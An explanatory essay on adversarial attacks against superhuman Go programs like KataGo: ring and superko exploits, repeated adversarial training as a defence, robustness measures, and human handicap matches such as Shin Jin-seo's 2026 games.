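FAR AI's page *Vision transformer* describes one of the losses. The transformer completed a ring on move 248 and captured the stones inside it on move 255. The adversary then built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it on move 335. Pelrine also used a ring to beat the transformer without a computer's help.

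Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and that self-play is a likely remaining explanation. Their experiment shows that convolutional networks aren't the only ones with this weakness. But a broader version of Wu's explanation remains possible, because a transformer can also learn a method that works for ordinary groups and fails on rings if its training games contain too few rings to correct it. Before the experiment, Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

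Mixing the two designs seems to help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two networks, each with ten blocks of layers. One was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, had three transformer blocks among its convolutional ones. (The Wu here is Ti-Rong Wu, not KataGo's developer.) The team trained both networks on a million games by strong human players and had each play 720 games against Wang and colleagues' adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring.

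| Test | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging whether rings live | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which the attack worked | 70% | 24% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59% | 80% |

The error in the first row is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the actual owner, where −1 stands for one owner and 1 for the other. A fully confident wrong prediction therefore has an error of 4. A network that was always fully confident would have an average error of 1.07 if it were wrong about 27% of the time, and 2.58 if wrong about 65% of the time. These percentages are close to the shares of games in which the attack worked.

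The mixed network is clearly better at recognising rings, but the adversary had not trained against it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe until an adversary trained specifically against it. The mixed network might lose far more than 24% of its games to an adversary trained in the same way.

The convolutional network had learned only from human games, yet the attack worked against it 70% of the time, so self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Human games also contain very few large rings. A lack of examples, combined with a method that works for almost every other group, explains all of these results better than convolution or self-play alone.

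Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack against the transformer networks that KataGo adopted in 2026. Such a test would be useful, but if the networks resisted the attack, it would be hard to tell whether this was because of the new design or KataGo's training on ring positions.

### Ladders

Go programs had trouble with long-range patterns before anyone attacked them with rings. The best-known example is the ladder, which is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Here Black (X) is chasing a white group:

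```
6  . . . . . . .
5  . . . X . . .
4  . . X O O X .
3  . X O O X . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

White's only liberty is E5. If White plays there, the group has two liberties, at E6 and F5. Black takes E6, which leaves one, and the same pattern, called a ladder, continues diagonally across the board. Black captures the whole group if the ladder reaches the edge, but if it runs into a white stone on the way, White usually escapes, leaving Black with many weak stones. A single stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide whether the ladder works.

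Neither player has much choice at each step of a ladder, but the sequence can last for dozens of moves. According to Wang and colleagues, Go programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu gave its network the results of ladders as inputs.

Networks can learn a lot about ladders by themselves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* found one channel in Leela Zero that is overwhelmingly important for detecting stones that would break a ladder. This channel appears at almost the earliest point in the network that information from distant stones can reach. Training can correct a network's errors about ladders because ladders come up often, but large rings are too rare for this to happen.

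Wu's solution for ladders also depended on knowing about the problem, as did the one for the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening in which one unusual move can be essential. KataGo handles this opening because Wu added many variations of it to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had no such training. It fell behind in the opening and lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, but won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid the flying dagger.

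### Can self-play get stuck in circles?

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only to beat its latest version can cycle forever. If it starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version beats the one before, but an opponent who knows which version is playing can always win. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019, in a paper that Wang and colleagues cite, that self-play may fail to settle in games with such cycles.

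A program can avoid this by training against the average of all its earlier versions. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors those versions have played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. The best reply is paper, which would beat five of those moves and lose to two. Playing paper makes it more common, until scissors becomes the best reply. Over time the average approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit.

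Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of this kind of self-play lead to unexploitable play. But these versions require the program to find the best reply at every step. In Go it can't, and a program that misjudges rings may never discover that it should attack one.

A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* describes how misjudging rings could lead to a cycle. A network that can't recognise rings in general might lose to them in the top left corner and learn to avoid them only there. The attacker would then switch to another corner, and by the time it returned to the top left, the network might no longer avoid rings there.

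*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by Czarnecki and colleagues, argues that circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter less among stronger players. The height of the top stands for skill, and its width shows how much room there is for circles among players of similar skill. The top narrows towards the high-skill end, so self-play might get caught in circles early on but should escape them as the program gets stronger.

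KataGo's losses don't directly refute this, because the adversary plays ordinary Go like a beginner. The strongest players might still form few circles in which each beats the next. But the losses do show that a program can be very strong overall and still be easy for a much weaker player to beat, so a high rating doesn't show that self-play has removed a program's serious weaknesses.

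## Can training remove the weaknesses?

The obvious repair is to add the dangerous positions to KataGo's training games. Its developer, David Wu, began doing this in December 2022, and Tseng and colleagues later tried a more aggressive version with nine rounds of attack and defence. Both repairs worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on, but each time a retrained adversary found another way to win, usually with a slightly different ring.

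### What would count as a repair

Tseng and colleagues use three tests of robustness, which means playing well even against the worst opponent.

**Human robustness** is tested with an imaginary observer who knows exactly when the program is about to go wrong. At any such moment, the observer may ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some moves in the program's place. If that person would consistently and intentionally win a game that the program goes on to lose, the program fails the test. The observer is necessary because a person couldn't tell when to step in and would usually make the program's play worse. The win must be intentional to rule out luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may happen to save a ring.

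**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program at a chosen rate, such as half its games, while using no more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper limit. For a rate of half the games, we know before any experiment that the limit is no higher than the computation used to train the program, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent.

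**Inference-compute robustness.** A robust program should be able to correct its mistakes by searching more. The test compares how quickly the program's win rate rises with the number of visits when it plays an adversary and when it plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

None of the defended programs passed the human test. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur would almost always respond correctly by capturing the group inside the ring, which has few liberties and cannot be defended.

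### KataGo's added positions

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions that Wu had written by hand after studying the original adversary's games. Online players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from these positions as usual, so the network trains on results that reflect whether the ring lived.

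The original adversary stopped winning. Researchers then resumed its training against the repaired networks:

| KataGo network | Time since ring training began | KataGo's visits per move | Retrained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
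| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% |

Each network faced a different adversary, and some adversaries were better than others, so the rising numbers don't mean that ring training made KataGo worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that network.

The May 2024 result is the most informative because Wu had already responded to the previous attacks. In February 2024 he added positions to the training from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network. The cyclic adversary's win rate then fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The other adversary, which used a new trick involving superko, went from winning 91% of its games to winning none of 200 at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary from May 2023 and trained it against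 the repaired network for another 293 GPU-days. That is 0.7% of the computation used to train the network it beat, or 9% counting all the adversary's earlier training. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped.

This adversary builds a larger, more oblong ring. FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the adversary has outlined the inner group by move 63, then plays around it for more than 50 moves before starting to surround the ring. KataGo completes the ring on move 198, too late to save it, and the adversary captures it on move 233.

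More search helped KataGo against this adversary, but much less than expected. For the 2022 network, each doubling of the search added about 200 Elo points against ordinary opponents. At that rate, going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits would have cut the adversary's win rate from 75% to about 3%, but it fell only to 56%. The estimate is rough because the gain per doubling comes from an older network and smaller searches, but Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing KataGo's results against the adversary with its results against a copy of itself.

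Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur who had copied the original attack, also copied the new ones. He needed more than 20 attempts at the attack on the December network before he won at 512 visits. In the winning game, he made KataGo's last chance to save the ring coincide with a threat to cut off and capture part of it. KataGo let him take that part, which left it well ahead as long as the rest survived. It then had one move to save the rest by capturing part of the inner group, but played elsewhere.

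The larger ring was easier for him. After two failed attempts, he beat the December network at 4,096 visits, eight times as much search. So a strong amateur could still use the attack to beat a network trained on ring positions.

### The gift attack

The superko trick doesn't need a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the superko rule then stops KataGo from taking one back. Here is a simplified example in the corner of a larger board, with KataGo as Black (X):

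```
5  X X X . .
4  O O X . .
3  . O X . .
2  O O X X .
1  . X . X .
   A B C D E
```

White's group has one eye, at A3, and is dead. If White plays A1, the group has only one liberty left and Black captures it by playing A3. Black can also remove the group without any risk by connecting at C1 first, then playing A1 and A3. The mistake is to play A1 straight away:

1. KataGo plays A1. Its stones at A1 and B1 now have a single liberty, at C1.
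2. The adversary plays C1 and captures both.
3. KataGo would like to play B1, which would capture the stone at C1. But that would make the board look exactly as it does in the diagram, so positional superko forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary plays B1, which connects its stone at C1 to the group and makes a second eye at A1. The dead group is now alive.

The ordinary ko rule would allow the recapture, because it forbids only an immediate return to the position before the opponent's last move. Even then, KataGo would have gained nothing, because the board would be as it was before, with White to play, as if KataGo had passed.

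KataGo can also escape if it has a good threat elsewhere. Once the adversary answers the threat, the board has two new stones, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. The adversary therefore needs a board with few such threats.

*Positional adversarial training* shows a game in which KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first sacrifices two stones at move 206, which does no harm at that point. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, and from then on another sacrifice there would save the adversary's group. KataGo makes that sacrifice at move 344. It still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 the same thing happens on the left side, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

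The adversary won 91% of its games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which an earlier KataGo comparison put superhuman play. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. But that input covers only the current position, and to avoid the gift, KataGo has to predict that a move it would otherwise play two turns later will be illegal.

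More search defends against the gift attack much better than against the strongest cyclic attacks. Pelrine won with it when KataGo used one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. His explanation is that the rest of the board must be balanced so that KataGo finds no better move elsewhere, yet doesn't search the area closely enough to detect the danger. That balance gets harder to find as KataGo searches more.

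The ring training probably didn't cause this weakness. When Tseng and colleagues told Wu about it, he checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The researchers found the attack by starting from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings. If they had continued training only the finished version, they might well have concluded that rings were KataGo's only serious problem.

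### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's added training positions always came after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to find new attacks before attackers did, using a method called iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the adversary that had beaten it. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo.

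In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play, so each self-play game provides about twice as much policy data, and self-play supplied about 90% of that data overall. In preliminary tests, a self-play share of 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go, while a share of 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

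At 256 visits, KataGo was soon winning more than 95% of its games against the current round's adversary. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, partly because the games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data. But it rarely won 100% of its games, even against opponents that play badly by any normal standard, and it was still easy to beat when it searched very little.

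The adversaries kept using rings, but they changed how they built them:

- In round 1, the adversary made a small living group inside the ring and let KataGo have an eye.
- In round 2, the inner group was very large.
- In rounds 4 to 6, the adversary first built its own territory, then let KataGo invade and cut off a small group at the edge.
- In rounds 7 and 8, the inner group contained ko fights.
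- In round 9, it was usually a diamond of four stones, close to the smallest possible.

To a person, these are all the same attack, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. KataGo had to learn to defend against each variation separately.

After the ninth defence round, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All of the adversary's training, including that of the original version, took 26% as much computation as training the KataGo it attacked. The last round alone took less than 4%.

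They also trained a separate adversary that had never played the KataGo versions from rounds 1 to 8. It started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, but learned a ring attack instead. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

This adversary gets KataGo to connect its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap one point wide. It is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects on the other. But connecting fills one of the group's own liberties. In a game described in FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary spends more than 100 moves surrounding the ring and then threatens one joint after another. KataGo connects at moves 218, 220 and 222, and the adversary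 captures the ring on move 223. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left with a single liberty.

Another new adversary begins by passing several times. In one game it played its first stone on move 9. It won about 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Nobody knows whether the passes help. They may produce positions that were rare in KataGo's training, or suit the way this adversary later builds long groups near the edge.

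The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With both programs using 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended version, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Wu uses a much smaller share of special games in KataGo's public training, which weakens its ordinary play less but gives the network fewer chances to learn the defence.

### Do attackers keep the advantage?

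Tseng and colleagues think their results suggest that attackers have the advantage. A defender has to deal with every variation of an attack, while an attacker needs only one that still works. Attackers can also reuse old work. After Wu's repair in February 2024, nobody had to rediscover ring attacks, and 293 more GPU-days were enough to overcome the repair.

Over the nine rounds, the defence training took 282 GPU-days and the attack training took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Once an attack is known, KataGo can learn to stop it with relatively little compute. Perhaps the defence training was working but there was too little of it, in which case a large enough collection of attacks would eventually cover the remaining variations.

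There is some evidence for that. The final defended program lost 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, while the undefended 2022 network still lost 82% to the original adversary at a million. Wu's second set of positions also took effect faster than his first, which had needed several hundred million training steps. All nine defence rounds added only about 2% to the number of steps in KataGo's original training. Wu's defence therefore used a tiny share of special games for a long time, while the nine-round defence used a large share for a short time. Nobody has published a test of a large share over a long run.

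I find the "too little" explanation only half convincing. A person who has seen one ring captured understands the next one, whatever the shape of the group inside. KataGo trained against nine adversaries, lost thousands of rings, and still misjudged a ring around four stones in a diamond. More examples will presumably stop more variations of the attack, but these experiments give little reason to expect KataGo to eventually learn the general rule.

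The 18-to-1 ratio is also less encouraging than it looks, because a defender who wants to stop attacks before others find them has to both find the attacks and train against them. Finding attacks took the most compute, and the researchers cut several attack rounds short because progress was slow or needed too much compute. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were weak against the KataGo versions they trained against, so KataGo may have learned little from the defence rounds that followed.

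It is hard to tell when such a program has become safe, because a stalled training run may mean that no good attack exists or just that this run got stuck. Two of the new adversaries stopped improving and won almost nothing at 4,096 visits, which could have passed for a successful defence. But the adversary from the ninth round won 42% at 16 times as much search, although it too had trained only against KataGo with up to 512 visits. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep searches.

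### Other ways to train

Tseng and colleagues found in their third experiment that changing the network to a transformer didn't remove the weakness either. They suggest several other approaches but did not test them.

One approach is to find attacks with less computation. At present an adversary has to play its way to a position that KataGo misjudges, which may take 200 moves. Latent adversarial training skips this step. It directly changes the values inside the network until the network makes a mistake, then trains it to give the right answer despite the changes. This could produce far more failures with the same amount of computation, though some of them might not correspond to any position that can arise on a board.

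Another is to train against a population of opponents instead of only the latest version. A method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) works like this:

1. Keep a collection of strategies and record how often each beats each of the others.
2. Calculate the best mixture of them, the one that does as well as possible against its worst opponent in the collection.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture, and add it to the collection.
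4. Repeat until no new strategy gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with rock, PSRO adds paper. The best mixture of those two is to play only paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the collection, the best mixture is one third of each, and the process stops. In Go, step 3 is essentially the training of an adversary, so PSRO could discover ring attacks by itself. But it would have to train those attacks, and attack training was already the bottleneck in the nine rounds.

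DeepMind's DeepNash aims directly for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each strategy in the pair has zero exploitability. To keep training from cycling through the same strategies, DeepNash adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once training settles, the result becomes the new reference and the process repeats.

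DeepNash reached the level of human experts in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, according to Tseng and colleagues. That shows the method can run on a very large game. But DeepNash only approximates an equilibrium, and its network learns from games it plays against itself. If those games almost never contain an attack on a ring, it could misjudge such an attack just as KataGo did. Its success against people in Stratego doesn't rule this out, since KataGo had also beaten people before anyone trained an adversary against it.

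Another defence would be to keep updating the program during an attack. The adversaries trained against frozen copies of KataGo, often for hundreds of thousands of games. A program on a server could detect a long series of strange games and learn from them as they happen. This would not protect KataGo in its present form, because anyone can download a copy and attack it in private.

### Since 2024

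The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. A stronger and larger KataGo network came out that same month, but the researchers would have had to update their modified version of the program to test it. No published experiment appears to have trained an adversary against any of KataGo's later networks, including its transformers.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a live stream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing senselessly. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), reports him saying that researchers had trained very weak programs to beat strong ones and that people then found they could do the same. He said the human plays chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position gradually collapses. He added that this works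 even if the program starts with nine extra stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about it. The day before, 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026) had reported the same claim under a headline about winning by playing dumb rather than by real strength.

His account closely matches what Wang, Gleave and Pelrine had published by 2023, including the win with a nine-stone handicap. He may have been describing that work. The post includes no game records and doesn't specify which version of which program lost or how much it searched, so his statement isn't evidence that the 2026 networks are still vulnerable.

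"Playing senselessly" also makes the attack sound easier than it is. Pelrine's moves looked odd, but he was carefully building a ring and making sure he could capture it in time. Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible, since similar programs such as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo lost to the same attack. But DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't test the claim.

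## How strong are the programs against people and against perfect play?

Because an adversary that loses to amateurs can beat KataGo, KataGo's strength depends on the opponent. There are three ways to measure it:

- **Results against ordinary opponents**, who simply try to play well. Elo ratings measure this.
- **Distance from perfect play**, or how many points the program would lose to a player who never makes a mistake.
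- **Loss against the worst opponent**, who plays whatever works best against this particular program. Exploitability measures this.

A program can do well on two of these and terribly on the third. Suppose a game ends in a tie if both sides play perfectly. Program A gives away 2 points per game through small errors. It also misjudges one rare shape and loses 100 points when that shape appears, but an opponent has to give up 20 points to build it. Program B gives away 10 points per game and has no such weakness.

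| Opponent | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player, who gives away 12 points | wins by 10 | wins by 2 |
| Perfect player | loses by 2 | loses by 10 |
| Worst opponent | loses by 82 | loses by 10 |

A perfect player never builds the shape, because it loses 20 points if the opponent replies correctly. So A does worst against an opponent who doesn't play perfectly.

### Measuring the gap in stones

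When one side wins almost every even game, the win rate is a poor measure of the gap in strength. Handicap stones measure it better, because one can add them until both sides win about equally often.

In Lantz's August 2026 interview *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse counts a two-stone handicap as one and a half free moves, since moving first is already worth half a move. He values the advantage at 18 to 18.5 points when White gets only half a point of komi. That makes a free move worth about 12 points, though elsewhere in the interview he puts a full stone at about 14.

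### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which he had chosen himself. Son, who reported on the match, quotes him as saying that people can't beat a program in an even game, but that three stones would give him the advantage.

Shin had five hours per game, plus overtime of 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the Korean newspaper 경향신문's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. The report doesn't name the network, but it was probably convolutional, because the first official version of KataGo that could play using transformers came out eight days after the last game. KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

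Shin lost the first game and won the other two. The last column shows how much of his head start, taken as 18.5 points, he lost in each:

| Game | Result | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned, about 28.8 points behind | 47.3 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones from three spaces away. According to Son, Shin told reporters that the move may have lost KataGo a point, but that it made his month of preparation useless. Shin later tried to split KataGo's stones, but he fell behind in the fight and lost five stones in a corner. The figure of 47.3 probably exaggerates the difference in skill, because a player who is behind has to take risks.

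In the second game Shin chose the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that KataGo's developer had specially trained the program to handle. The players made 53 moves in about five minutes, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse told Lantz that Shin could play the sequence correctly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Shin later cut through a large group in the centre and survived the counterattack, though he said afterwards that he had briefly expected to lose.

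In the third game, Shin avoided big fights and sometimes accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, according to The Korea Times.

None of this resembles the ring attack. Morse said that adversarial strategies had played no part in Shin's wins. He also said that the ring attack no longer works against KataGo, but that goes beyond the published evidence, since retrained adversaries got past each repair that researchers tested.

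Shin told reporters that he still wasn't confident he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones, and that his result didn't compare with Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo in an even game. Before the match he had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones, even in practice, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

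Three games is also a very small sample. Morse estimates that FineArt, a strong Chinese program, wins about 90% of its online games when it gives professionals two stones. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of the three about 3% of the time. With a 30% chance, he would have done so 22% of the time. He probably did better than FineArt's usual opponents would have, but KataGo could still be the favourite at two stones. Shin also had far more time to think than those opponents, who get one minute per move.

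### Why were two stones enough?

Many Go players had expected a larger gap. The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought even a handicap of six stones might be necessary. Programs have become much stronger since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and KataGo's 2022 network, with 4,096 visits per move, has an estimated rating about 1,250 points above the human record. At that gap, a player at the record rating would win about one even game in 1,300.

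But a large Elo gap can correspond to a small gap in points. Suppose KataGo outscores a top player by 15 points on average, and the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The player then wins an even game about once in 740 tries, an Elo gap of about 1,150. With a head start of 18 points, the same player wins 73% of the games. Real margins vary more, as Shin's three games show, but the example explains how someone with almost no chance in an even game can be the favourite with two stones.

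People have also improved by studying the programs. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional, said that without the past ten years of learning, even three stones would have been difficult. In the forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, one user estimates that the best current programs are at least two stones stronger than AlphaGo. If that is right, Shin may now be about as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Lee, but the user gives no games to support the estimate.

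Learning from programs can't be the whole explanation, because other professionals can study the same programs and have done much worse. *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (김, 2026) reports that many of them lost to KataGo in practice games even with a three-stone handicap, and that some lost with four. Shin is exceptional, and he had spent months preparing to play KataGo.

Results at larger handicaps depend heavily on the conditions. In April 2026 an unidentified program played professionals who had only five minutes each plus overtime. According to a tally in the forum thread *Code Name* (xela, 2026), the professionals lost the only three-stone game on time, won the only four-stone game, won one of three games with five stones, and won both games with six. A commenter in *Anyone else looking forward to this?* blamed the five-stone losses on poor moves, and argued that a player used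 to handicap games would keep every group safe and not get greedy.

The settings may have made KataGo weaker than it could have been. When its opponent has a two-stone handicap, KataGo starts from a lost position and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes. But its search normally evaluates moves against the replies KataGo would play, so it gives little weight to a complicated move that a person might answer wrongly but KataGo would not. Shin also said that the program doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind.

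KataGo has a handicap mode that addresses this problem. In training, a copy that searches a lot plays against one that searches little, and so learns which aggressive moves work against a weaker opponent. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on Jane Street's developer blog, already described KataGo as popular for handicap play. But Morse told Lantz that this mode was apparently off during the match.

That explanation is in some doubt, because Morse also found KataGo's strange second move in the first game, which Shin lost, extremely unlikely without the handicap mode. The sponsors have talked about a yearly match and may turn the mode on next time, which would test the explanation much better. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) recounts a similar surprise from December 2019, when Lee Sedol took a small handicap against the Korean program HanDol and won a game.

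### How much better could anyone play?

Perhaps the gap is small because KataGo is already close to perfect play. Morse guesses that it is within one stone, or about 14 points, of a perfect player who doesn't know its weaknesses, and he would be surprised if such a player gained more than about 7 points on it. He reasons that when KataGo plays itself or other top programs, the games are extremely close and most mistakes lose a fraction of a point.

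Close games between programs are weak evidence, though, because programs that share a blind spot won't exploit it in each other. The two best programs for the board game Awari, Marvin and Softwari, were thought to play almost perfectly until researchers solved the game in 2002. The solution showed that they chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, according to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025).

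Nobody can calculate perfect play for a whole game on the full board, but Husna and Müller calculated it for some endgames. They used puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small separate areas. An exact solver works out each area and combines the results. The basic set has 22 puzzles, and White can win each by half a point with correct play.

A strong KataGo network found a correct first move in 58% of these puzzles without search and in 74% with 100 visits. With more search, the success rate rose at first and then started to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one when it searched longer. In another, it never found the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits almost all of its search had gone to a losing move.

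Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from easier positions that KataGo should win. With 500 visits per move, it won 90.8% of the games in one set and all of the games in the other. Its typical mistake was to prefer a simple capture to a move worth slightly more.

These results don't refute Morse's guess. The puzzles require unusual precision, and a mistake of a point or less is enough to lose them. A program can be very close to perfect play in points and still lose games it was winning. The puzzles also test only the endgame, and most of KataGo's errors may come much earlier, where no solver can check them.

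Long before the programs existed, professionals guessed how far they were from perfect play, usually by asking how many handicap stones they would need against God. In *Code Name*, one forum member recalls that some claimed they would always win with three or four. Another quotes Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, from memory. In that account, Go said the result would be uncertain with two stones, but he would be quite sure of winning with three and would bet his life on four.

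If Shin needs two stones against KataGo, and KataGo would need at most one against a perfect player, Shin would need about three against perfect play, which fits Go Seigen's guess. But the first figure comes from three games, the second is a guess, and handicaps may not add up exactly. For most professionals, the old guesses look too optimistic, since some have lost to KataGo even with four stones.

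### Is KataGo superhuman?

Shin needed a head start of two stones. Kellin Pelrine, a much weaker player, used the ring attack to beat a KataGo-based bot after giving it a head start of nine stones. Judged by handicaps, KataGo would therefore rank above Shin and far below Pelrine, although Shin would surely beat Pelrine. Since the attack became public, people have disputed whether such a program should be called "superhuman."

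The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, from February 2023, argues that the programs shouldn't be called superhuman because strong human players can beat the best of them. The argument has merit, because the attack uses only legal moves and competitors in any sport study their opponents' weaknesses. A program that loses to a prepared amateur hasn't surpassed people at winning games of Go, at least when people may play however they like.

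The usual reply is that "superhuman" describes play against opponents who don't use the attack. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". KataGo's developer, David Wu, calls strong programs superhuman on average but not in the worst case. The original paper's title has also varied. FAR AI's page for the paper has "Superhuman Go AIs" in the heading but "Professional-Level Go AIs" in the suggested citation. Wang and colleagues had also used the second wording in another version of the paper.

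Another LessWrong post, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, describes this as a stage that some programs pass through, in which people lose if they play normally but can still win reliably with tactics aimed at the program. In the next stage even those tactics fail, and the post gives chess as the example. The KataGo of 2022 was clearly in the earlier stage. No published test shows which stage today's networks are in.

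The attack doesn't show that people understand Go better than KataGo does. KataGo judges ordinary positions well enough that Shin prepares with it, and a professional who plays normally against it in an even game has almost no chance. People have weaknesses too, but theirs are harder to find because nobody can play a million training games against an unchanging copy of a player like Shin.

But a person learns from losing a ring of stones, while a downloaded copy of KataGo doesn't. Wu's wording is the best here because he specifies which opponents the claim covers, with "on average" and "in the worst case". On the evidence so far, KataGo is superhuman on average, but no version that researchers have seriously attacked has been superhuman in the worst case.
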